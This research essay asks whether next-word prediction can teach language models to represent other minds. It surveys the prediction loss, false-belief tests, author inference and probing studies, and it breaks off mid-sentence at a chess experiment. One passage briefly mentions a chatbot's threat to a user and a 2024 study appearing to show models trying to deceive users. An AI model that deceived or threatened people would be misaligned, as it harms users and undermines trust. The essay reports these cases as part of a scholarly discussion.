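# Can next-word prediction teach a language model to model other minds? The arguments, the tests and the alternative training signals

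## Next-word prediction and what it means to model a mind

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of existing writing. People wrote most of that text, prompted by their beliefs, their desires and the readers they had in mind. Researchers disagree about whether practice at predicting such text is enough for a model to learn to represent those beliefs and desires, or whether that takes some other kind of training. Much of the dispute is about what the training rewards and what would count as success.

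### The prediction loss

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model reads and predicts those.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that assigned the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

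Now move along one place. With "all" in the text, the model gives 0.77 to "the", and if "the" does come next the loss there is about 0.26. The average over the two positions is 0.54. Training adjusts the network to bring this average down over a whole corpus:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually came next and $T$ is the number of predictions. Researchers also report the log-probability of a text, which is the same sum without the minus sign or the averaging. For "all the" it is −1.08. A log-probability closer to zero means the model predicted the text better.

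The formula has no term for truth, meaning or minds. What a network represents affects the loss only by changing the probabilities it gives to the actual tokens. In a hundred-token story, exactly one token might depend on what a character believes. If one model gives that token a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and they agree on every other token, their losses differ by 0.59 at that token and by less than 0.006 on average over the story. That average difference is small, but a corpus contains many stories.

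The model also has no influence on the text during this training. After each prediction, the training program supplies the true next token instead of the model's guess, a procedure called teacher forcing. A bad guess about what a speaker in a dialogue will say next raises the loss, but the speaker never reacts to it.

### From base model to assistant

This first and longest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and fragments of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, answers with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

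Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the prediction loss but train the model on chosen examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a network trained on people's preferences between responses, or from an automatic check of, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right.

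*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes pretraining from reinforcement learning by where the data come from. Pretraining uses passive data, a corpus collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning uses data from the model's own interactions. This difference may matter more for modelling other minds than the change of loss does, because another agent can respond to the model's actions only when the two interact.

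The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Lambert puts post-training at only about 5% of the computing behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, but says post-training's share has grown rapidly since then.

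The Olmo developers also deliberately mixed instruction data and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) into midtraining, a step of 100 billion tokens late in base training. So when a recent base model passes a test of social reasoning, it may not have learned to do so from ordinary human writing.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term dates from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. It is called a "theory" because we can't observe others' beliefs directly and have to infer them from what others say and do.

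Psychologists often test this with false beliefs, because when a belief is true, a child who ignores other people's minds and simply reports how things are will still predict behaviour correctly. In the classic false-belief test, as described in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022), Sally leaves her ball in a basket and goes away, and Ann moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child must then say where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally left the ball there and didn't see Ann move it.

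An experimenter can turn this into a prediction problem for a language model by ending the story with "Sally will look for the ball in the" and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "basket" and "box".

A single correct answer proves little. The experimenter also needs a true-belief version, in which Sally stays and watches the move, so that the right answer changes to "box". Fixed habits then give themselves away:

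| How the answer arises | Sally was away | Sally watched |
|---|---|---|
| From what Sally saw | basket (right) | box (right) |
| Always the latest location | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Always the original location | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |

Sap and colleagues thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was relying on a habit of naming the latest location. Psychologists also guard against simple response habits when they test people. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a 24-trial video task, tested on patients with brain damage, that includes 8 false-belief trials and 4 true-belief trials. The true-belief trials reveal whether someone has been scoring well by always choosing the box opposite the one a woman in the video points to.

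False-belief tests also need to rule out memory errors. In *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, a child got credit for the belief question only after correctly saying where the object had been at the start and where it was now.

Even with these controls, a model could still use shortcuts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. A true-belief version would catch this shortcut, since the answer would then be the bedroom, but experimenters can only control for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

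### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues use this problem to separate two things people might mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. A person sees an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M$ behind it, and a model given the same action infers $M'$. People might mean that the model reaches the same answer as the person, $M = M'$. They might also mean that it gets from the action to the answer by the same procedure, $f = f'$, where $f$ is the person's procedure and $f'$ is the model's.

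They compare this to multiplication. A lookup table gives the right product for every pair of numbers it contains without doing any multiplication. If an engineer adds each failed problem to the table, the score rises but the method doesn't change. They make the same point with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot, but its passing the test would teach us nothing about self-recognition.

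This partly explains why the literature looks so contradictory. According to Hu and colleagues, most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching human answers, while most denials rest on altered stories that models fail on. Researchers conclude from these failures that the models must have computed their answers differently from us. Both sides can be right, because a model can match human answers through a different computation.

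Hu and colleagues favour looking at the computation, but they are wary of using altered stories to do so. One well-known alteration puts popcorn in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate". Some models that had passed the original version still predicted that a person looking at the bag would think it held chocolate. Those models may have been unable to handle beliefs, or they may have failed to infer that a person can see inside a transparent bag, which is a gap in physical rather than psychological knowledge. In a later experiment, people also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

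The computational standard is also difficult to apply, because nobody has settled what $f$ is in humans. People may hold a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions and run it backwards. They may simulate the other person using their own decision-making, or go more directly from visible cues to mental states. A network might accurately track who believes what by a method that no human uses, and that ought to count as success if the question is what a kind of training can teach. A sensible standard is therefore that the network has an internal state that changes when the other agent's belief changes, and that keeps doing so in situations unlike those in the training text. This is stricter than requiring correct answers on a list of known stories, but it doesn't require the network to copy the human procedure.

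Such a state also isn't necessarily specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traced one model's correct answers partly to components that also respond to out-of-date photographs and to copied variables in Python code.

### Author, character and partner

Sally is a character in a story, but a language model might represent other kinds of minds too. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) distinguishes the agent who produced a text from "other agents mentioned within it". A model in use also deals with a person or system outside the text, the one it is talking to.

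The *author* is whoever wrote the text. Andreas considers how a model might continue a sentence that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge are little help. A plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes this would believe, and since the sentence mentions no other person, that someone is its writer.

A *character* appears in the text. In another of Andreas's examples, Pat is about to watch a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the bowling ball to land first, and then added that this was incorrect. The model thus gave Pat and the narrator different beliefs within two sentences.

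A *partner* is whoever the model is interacting with. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'll delete the old folder now, since you've copied everything", when the copying had failed halfway. A good reply depends on recognising the user's false belief and changes what the user does next.

The roles can overlap. The user with the folder is a partner because they will read the model's reply and act on it, but they are also the author of part of the conversation.

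A result about one of these minds does not settle the others. A network could use vocabulary and tone to sort texts by kind of author and still lose track of which character had left the room. Another might track every character in a story but do nothing useful when its own user is mistaken. Predicting correctly what a partner will do (literal theory of mind) also differs from using that prediction to choose one's own actions well (functional theory of mind).

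### What would have to be true

For next-word prediction to teach a model about other minds in a way that matters in use, three things have to hold.

1. **The loss has to reward it.** Representing an agent's beliefs must improve the prediction of actual tokens beyond what cheaper cues already provide. If stories nearly always state outright what their characters think, there is little left to gain. This depends on the text and the formula, and one can argue about it without training anything.
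2. **Training has to find it.** A better solution may exist and the network may still settle on a shortcut that is almost as good, especially if the cases that tell them apart are rare. Here one needs tests, and preferably a look inside the network. Andreas's claim is a modest one: current models *sometimes* infer *approximate, partial* representations of beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. **The model has to use it when it acts.** Andreas also claims that these representations, once inferred, causally influence the text that the model goes on to write. Acting well towards a partner takes something further. In the folder example, a model might give high probability to a later message in which the user complains of lost files, and still reply "Good idea".

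Hu and colleagues leave open which training objective and what kind of text could produce theory of mind. They suggest controlled experiments, such as testing whether the ability appears during pretraining or only with fine-tuning, or training models on corpora with and without words such as "know" and "believe". Without such comparisons, a finished assistant's success on a false-belief test is weak evidence about what next-word prediction can teach, because the assistant has also been through the later stages of training.

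## The argument that written text teaches too little about minds

In 2022, many AI researchers expected that bigger models trained on more text would keep gaining new abilities, including social ones. Sap and colleagues argued that scale alone was unlikely to be enough because models learn from what they called static text, such as news articles, books and Wikipedia entries. People write these for a general audience, and readers can follow them without knowing the writer. The argument draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use context and guesses about each other's intentions to work out what words mean.

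### Four gaps in static text

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, which researchers call reporting bias. A novelist might write that Maria's phone rang at three in the morning and that she grabbed it, without adding that calls at that hour often bring bad news or that Maria is frightened. A model trained on such sentences is given the call and Maria's reaction, but not the fear that connects them.

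Text also doesn't show why a writer chose certain words or which others the writer considered. Suppose someone asks "Where does Taylor live?" and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S." To conclude that the speaker either doesn't know or doesn't want to tell, the listener has to compare this answer with more specific ones the speaker could have given. Sap and colleagues worried that models learn only which words people used.

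Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a stronger claim about intent in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and concluded that a system trained on words alone cannot learn meaning. Sap and colleagues cited that paper but asked whether models could answer questions about people's emotions and mental states, leaving aside whether models "understand" language.

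Static text doesn't show how its readers reacted. Someone giving directions to the station in person can see that the listener is puzzled and explain again. Printed directions look the same whether their readers found the station or got lost, so a model learns from clear and confusing texts as if readers had understood them equally well.

Finally, most text focuses on one person at a time. A story about a nurse's first night shift will describe the nurse's worries at length but give a patient only one line. Training on such stories gives a model far more descriptions of protagonists' minds than of anyone else's.

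### The GPT-3 experiments

Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3 two sets of questions to find out whether it had these weaknesses. Each question in one set, SocialIQa, describes an everyday situation in a sentence or two, asks what someone wants, feels or will do, and offers three answers. They used 1,954 of these questions, put up to 35 solved examples in the prompt, and took the answer GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. The largest version got 55% right, where guessing would give 33%. Humans score 86.9% on these questions, according to *PALMs* (2026). A model that other researchers had fine-tuned on SocialIQa's training questions had already reached 83%, so neural networks of that period could learn the task when trained on examples of it.

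GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points worse on questions about other people than on questions about the person acting. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracy would save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. The right answer was that Tracy would let Aubrey know they were appreciated. These errors fit the idea that training text contains too little about secondary characters, but Sap and colleagues noted that GPT-3 might instead have misidentified the person a pronoun referred to.

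The other set, ToMi, has no pronouns. A program generates stories like the one about Sally and Ann and inserts irrelevant sentences. In one story, Noah and Nathan are in the garden, Evelyn likes the pumpkin, the banana is in the basket, Nathan leaves, and Noah moves the banana to the suitcase. GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of the factual questions, such as where the object really is. It got 55–60% on questions about what the characters thought, where guessing between the two locations would give 50%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 never passed 55% on these questions.

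These results show that GPT-3 was bad at the tasks, but not that static text was the reason. Sap and colleagues called that link speculation and didn't test it by training models on different kinds of text. ToMi also doesn't test some of the four gaps well, because its stories mention every arrival, departure and move that a reader needs to know about.

### How far later models have overtaken these scores

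Base models now come close to the human score on SocialIQa. Ettinger and colleagues report scores between 71% and 87% for the base models they compared. Part of the rise comes from a change in how researchers ask the questions. Sap and colleagues scored the probability of each answer's wording, whereas most recent evaluations show the model lettered options and compare the probabilities of the letters. *OLMES* (2024) found that stronger models do better with lettered options, while weaker ones often score around chance.

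| Model | What the researchers scored | SocialIQa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wording of each answer | 55% | Sap and colleagues |
| Falcon-7B | Wording of each answer | 60% | *OLMES* |
| Llama 3 70B | Lettered options | 79% | *OLMES* |
| GPT-4 | Lettered options | 79% | Sap and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B | Lettered options | 84% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Lettered options | 87% | Ettinger and colleagues |

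All of these except GPT-4 are base models. The prompts and question samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scores 77% in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison and about 63% in *Models Know Models Best* (2026).

Some models may also have seen the answers during training. When Sap and colleagues added the GPT-4 result in March 2023, they noted that OpenAI had found data from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests that includes these SocialIQa questions, in GPT-4's training data. Still, I doubt that leaks or formats explain the whole rise from 55% to more than 80% across so many developers' models.

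The ToMi result changed much less. GPT-4 got 59% of the mental-state questions right in March 2023, no better than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. On later tests of other kinds, models still track facts better than beliefs. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), since revised to cover newer models, compares how models answer questions about what people in a story think with how they answer questions about where people and objects are. Every model did far worse on the questions about thoughts, where GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-4 by only 9%.

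In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, every model was better at recalling past information than at reasoning about what another person knew or believed. The gap was 6.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 34.1% for the weakest model on this measure. Theory-of-mind scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%, so the best current systems do much better than GPT-3, which was close to guessing, though the systems tested are finished assistants rather than base models.

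### Missing information and missing incentive

People often confuse two claims about static text. One is that the text lacks the information a model would need about minds. The other is that the text contains this information, but the prediction loss doesn't reward a model for using it.

If Maria's story never reveals that she was frightened when her phone rang, and nothing later in it depends on her fear, no loss function can recover that fear from the text. But if her first words are "Who's hurt?", a model that represented her fear would have given those words a higher probability. The text then contains information about her fear, but it is an open question whether the improvement in prediction is large enough for a model to learn to represent it. Andreas's argument for prediction depends on improvements of this kind.

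The argument from reporting bias looks weaker given that writers often describe the effects of the facts they leave out. They may not say that someone is afraid, but they describe what that person does out of fear. Some writers also spell out the obvious. On advice forums, for example, people ask why a friend has gone quiet, and strangers explain at length what the friend is probably feeling.

The worry about unchosen words is only partly right. A model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so raising the probability of the word a speaker used leaves less for the others. After enough exchanges about where people live, a model can learn that most answers name a town and that "Somewhere in the U.S." is unusual. It doesn't directly learn why the speaker was vague, but the next line of the dialogue may supply the reason, for example if the other person replies "Fine, don't tell me."

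Dialogue and forum threads also record reactions. For example, one person posts instructions, another misreads them, and the first replies, "No, the other cable." Sap and colleagues recognised this and suggested dialogues as a better source than static text. But no existing thread contains a reaction to something the model itself wrote.

Many novels move between several characters' points of view, and even a small share of a huge corpus is a lot of text about secondary characters. But GPT-4 scored 7 points lower on SocialIQa when the questions were about someone other than the main character. This may be because there is less text about secondary characters, or because those questions are harder.

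Fiction can both help and hinder a model in learning about minds. A narrator who writes "Tom thought the letter was still in the drawer" supplies information about Tom's mind that the text might otherwise lack. But the model then doesn't need to work out Tom's belief from what he saw, so training can reward that inference less.

### Tiehen's causal argument

A more radical objection would apply even if the training text were full of dialogue. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that language models cannot have a theory of mind because it is a theory about causes, and they cannot learn causal relations.

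The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions about the world into three levels:

1. **Association:** how likely is $y$ if we observe $x$? This is $P(y \mid x)$.
2. **Intervention:** how likely is $y$ if we make $x$ happen? This is $P(y \mid do(x))$.
3. **Counterfactuals:** given what did happen, what would have happened if $x$ had been different?

Tiehen illustrates the difference with church records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain, or drought might lead people to pray and also tend to precede rain, in which case praying would have no effect on the rain. The correlation is the same either way, so a system that has only correlations can't determine which explanation is true. According to Pearl, it has to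 start with some causal assumptions.

Tiehen then adopts the view that people understand minds through a theory, which includes claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". In a toy version of the theory, bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone could learn the words "pain" and "anxiety" from a description of these causal roles, but only if they already understood "causes". Tiehen acknowledges that anyone who thinks people understand others by simulating them can reject this theory-based view.

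Tiehen argues that models can pass false-belief tests because the words for mental states are observable, even though the states themselves are hidden. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to observe as the word "crying". A model can learn which words go together without inferring any hidden cause.

Pearl himself gives the best reply, in the interview that Tiehen cites for Pearl's view of language models. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had reconsidered his proof because the training text could contain causal information. A model of rainfall records can learn only the correlation, but a language model can also learn from an economist's explanation that drought causes the prayers. In a later interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl said that models don't break the rules of his hierarchy, because they take in world models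 that people have already written down.

This refutes the argument that models *cannot* learn causal relations from text, but it doesn't show that they do. Pearl also told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He had guided it to a correct answer about a prisoner and a firing squad, but expected to have to start again with a problem about inoculations that had the same causal structure. Researchers can test this claim about generalisation, which Pearl made about the ChatGPT of 2023.

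Tiehen's point about mental terms also conflicts with reporting bias. If writers often leave feelings and beliefs unstated, those states are hidden from the model too, and it can't rely on the words for them. The ToMi story about the banana never uses "think" or "believe" about Nathan. To predict where he will look, a model has to use the fact that he left before the banana was moved.

Correct answers wouldn't persuade Tiehen in any case. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen expects language models to pass Pearl's test of causal questions eventually, and says this would be a failure of the test. Tiehen would find it better evidence if models regularly lied or made threats to get what they wanted, since an agent that understood minds would use that understanding everywhere. The examples Tiehen dismisses, including a threat that Microsoft's Bing chatbot never followed up, date from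 early 2023. Tiehen grants the relevance of a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that appears to show models trying to deceive users. This part of the argument therefore depends on how models behave, and can change with each new generation.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, similarly argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said they learn from examples of what people did in a situation, whereas an animal acts, sees the consequences and adjusts.

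Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user might respond and get a prediction. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in any substantial sense, because the model won't change if the user responds differently.

What people say about a physical event is clearly distinct from the event itself. The distinction is less clear in conversation, where what the other person says is what happens next. A model trained on a transcript predicts both speakers' lines, and each error changes the network's weights. Sutton is right about two narrower points. The replies in the transcript answer somebody else's words, so the model never finds out what its own words would have led to. After training, an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the weights.

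### The remedies Sap and colleagues proposed

If the information is missing, it could be added. Sap and colleagues suggested using text annotated with speakers' intentions and characters' mental states. Their examples were existing collections of annotated stories and "Social Stories", which people write to help autistic readers with social situations. Pretraining needs enormous amounts of text, and it would be expensive to have people annotate that much, so they suggested training on ordinary text first and adding the richer material afterwards.

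Some evidence suggests that a modest amount of such material helps. The model in *PALMs*, trained on written rationales for people's preferences, scored about 6 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SocialIQa questions about motivation, without training on SocialIQa.

If the incentive is missing, more text of the same kind may not help much. Sap and colleagues suggested changing the network or its training objective so that it keeps track of people. Earlier models followed each person or thing through a text, using labels that marked which words referred to it. Theory of mind would need much more than these labels, which can show that "she" refers to Sally but not what Sally believes. Such labels would also be hard to get at scale, so Sap and colleagues hoped for methods that wouldn't need them.

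Their third proposal was interaction, in which a model would predict what happens next and learn why it was wrong. Interaction could supply both the missing reactions and a reason to anticipate them. But they warned that agents trained in simulations often learn a narrow skill, such as describing objects in an image to a partner, and struggle outside the simulation.

Recorded interactions may not be a full substitute. *LUDIUS* fine-tuned a Qwen model on data that included a stronger model's recorded behaviour, and its success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Most of the gain came from the model carrying out its decisions more reliably. It still trailed the leading models mainly in reasoning, and it improved least in scenes with several people.

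Sap and colleagues saw no single best approach, but suggested that future work might pretrain models on static text, then continue training with feedback from people or from models that stand in for them. Developers were already training assistants on human feedback, and the March 2023 results gave an early indication of how much this helped. Human feedback raised GPT-3's SocialIQa score from 45% to 55% with no examples in the prompt. On ToMi, the newer models improved only on the factual questions. General feedback on whether a response is good doesn't specifically reward a correct guess about someone's beliefs. Researchers have since tried training models directly on people's reactions and on checkable guesses about what others know.

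## The argument that predicting text requires inferring its author

Andreas accepts that a language model sees only text and gets no direct evidence of anyone's mental states. But the people who wrote the text had beliefs and goals that affected which words they chose. A model that can work out from the first half of a document what kind of person is writing it will predict the second half better. On this view, inferring an author's state still improves prediction, even though the gaps in static text make it harder.

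### Text as a mixture of authors

Andreas uses the belief-desire-intention model to describe authors, an account of agency that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. These lead the agent to form intentions and act on them, sometimes by writing text, which is the only part of this process that the language model receives.

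Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ a possible next token, and $z$ the author's state, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind the text. Then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, z)$$

The first factor, $p(z \mid c)$, is the probability that the author is in state $z$, given the text so far. The second is the probability that an author in that state would write $x$ next.

Suppose doctors and homeopaths write equally many posts on a health forum, and the next word in a post about bruises will be either "ice" or "arnica". In this invented example, doctors write "ice" 90% of the time and homeopaths write "arnica" 90% of the time. A model that knows nothing about the author should give each word a probability of 0.5. But if the post opened with a phrase that homeopaths use four times as often as doctors, the probability that the author is a homeopath rises to 0.8, and the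 probability of "arnica" rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next word is "arnica", the probability that the author is a homeopath rises again, to about 0.97.

When a model generates text, it likewise starts with no particular author, and each word it produces narrows the range of people who could have written the text so far. This is how a model trained on text by millions of authors who contradict each other can still write a consistent document.

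The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any collection of documents with hidden authors. It doesn't show that a network computes the two factors, because a network could estimate $p(x \mid c)$ well in some other way. Andreas therefore also needs evidence from trained models.

### The evidence Andreas surveys

Andreas first built a miniature version of the situation, an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. A program generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and Andreas trained a small network to predict them. About a third of the articles the network then generated were consistent with type A, a third with type B and a third only with type O.

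Andreas also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the author's type from the network's internal activity. By the fifth token of an article, the probe was right 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. So prediction alone can teach a network to infer an author and use the inference. But this was an easy case, with only three types of author and clues to the author's type throughout each article.

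The other evidence comes from real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas treats the unit as representing a simple communicative intention, to praise or criticise a product.

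As evidence about beliefs, Andreas cites a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues, who used text adventures and descriptions of laboratory procedures. Their probes recovered the state of objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. After the researchers changed a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. However, these texts describe one observer whose beliefs match the facts. A model that tracked the objects and ignored the observer would do just as well, a problem that false-belief tests are meant to solve.

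The evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions, so the model must already have been able to produce some correct answers that it didn't give by default.

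*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) explains such results by supposing that truthful authors resemble each other, so a model can infer from the context that one of them is writing. The paper also considers whether the model picks up only superficial features of truthful writing.

Andreas says these experiments reveal narrow slices of beliefs, desires and intentions rather than general representations of them. Models of the time also produced text that no coherent author would write. In one sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it when they were a child. This sample and the successful one about Pat the physicist both came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so neither is good evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

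Later evidence for author inference is partly anecdotal. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5, an assistant model, can accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays. GPT-4's base model, which had no post-training, had earlier named the blogger Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. But Gwern has written a great deal online, so the model may have recognised a familiar style, which is different from working out what a stranger believes.

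In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend Andreas's view to current assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. They say that writing the continuation requires modelling what both characters believe and want. They may be right, but such rivalries are common in fiction, so the model could be following a familiar plot. A proper test would change what Linda knows and check whether the continuation changes too.

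### How strongly the loss rewards it

The argument says that inferring mental states improves prediction, but not by how much. To find out, compare two ideal predictors. One uses the whole context $c$. The other uses only a summary $s$, which leaves out the cues to what somebody believes. Each gives the best probabilities that its information allows. If $H$ is the average uncertainty about the next token $X$, the second predictor's extra loss per token is

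$$H(X \mid s) - H(X \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X \mid c)}{p(X \mid s)}\right] \ge 0$$

The difference is zero only if the missing cues never change the next token's probabilities, so using any cue that does change them improves prediction.

The logarithm here has base 2, so the unit is the bit, and a 50:50 choice between two words carries one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a character's false belief determines which of two words comes next, and tracking the belief moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the average gain is 0.53 bits. The model does better nine times out of ten, when it gives the right word a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and much worse the tenth time, when it gives the right word only 0.1.

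Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a false belief in this way. Like the 90:10 odds, this figure is invented, since the true one varies with the corpus. Averaged over all tokens, the gain is about 0.000005 bits. If a cue to the author, such as vocabulary or level of education, improves prediction by 0.05 bits on every token, its gain is some 9,400 times larger.

A network with limited capacity therefore gains much more from learning about authors than from learning about characters' mistakes. But training still weakly rewards learning about those mistakes, because a run of 5 trillion tokens, slightly shorter than Olmo 3's, would contain 50 million tokens that depend on a character's false belief.

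The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Simpler cues may already be enough to predict the word, as when the narrator states what the character thinks. But a single false belief can affect many words. Othello's false belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful shapes much of what he says from the third act on. The calculation also treats tracking false beliefs as a separate skill. If that skill draws on general-purpose components, as Sahin and colleagues' results suggest, a network may learn part of what it needs from text unrelated to minds.

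Information about the author seems to help models predict real text. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) trained a model on posts by about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users. When it predicted a person's next post, it also used a summary of that person's earlier ones. It did better than a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same posts one at a time. Some of this gain probably comes from topics that people return to, which a model can learn without representing anyone's beliefs.

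*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each document's web address in front of its text sped up pretraining. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

Such labels can also weaken the incentive to infer the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated artificial text from 32 related grammars, with the choice of grammar playing the part of the hidden author. Some of their networks saw a label identifying the grammar on half of the training documents, while others never saw one. The researchers then tested all of them without labels:

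| | No labels in training | Full labels on half the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss at token position 5 | 0.8867 | 0.8866 |
| Grammatical continuations of a 5-token prompt | 81% | 0% |
| Grammatical continuations of a 50-token prompt | 83% | 82% |

The losses were almost identical, but only the networks trained without labels could infer the grammar from a few tokens. Probes confirmed this, identifying the grammar in the fully labelled networks at only about the rate of chance after five tokens. So two models can have nearly the same average loss and differ greatly in how well they infer a hidden source. If the result carries over to fiction, training on narrators who regularly state what their characters think may make a model worse at inferring characters' thoughts from brief clues.

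### From the best predictor to a trained network

Even if the loss rewards inferring mental states, training may not find a way to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers people who say that language models are "just" predicting tokens by distinguishing what training rewards from what a network does inside. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but somebody doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training on prediction may produce all kinds of internal processes, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a model represents minds.

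*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Karvonen trained them to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online chess games, without giving them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The larger one still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and probes of its internal activations could identify what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

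Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill should help predict those moves. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% of the time on a network with random weights, because even random processing preserves some information about the moves. Training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the accuracy.

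To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games, and used the difference as a "skill vector". The network then played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with the vector added or subtracted:

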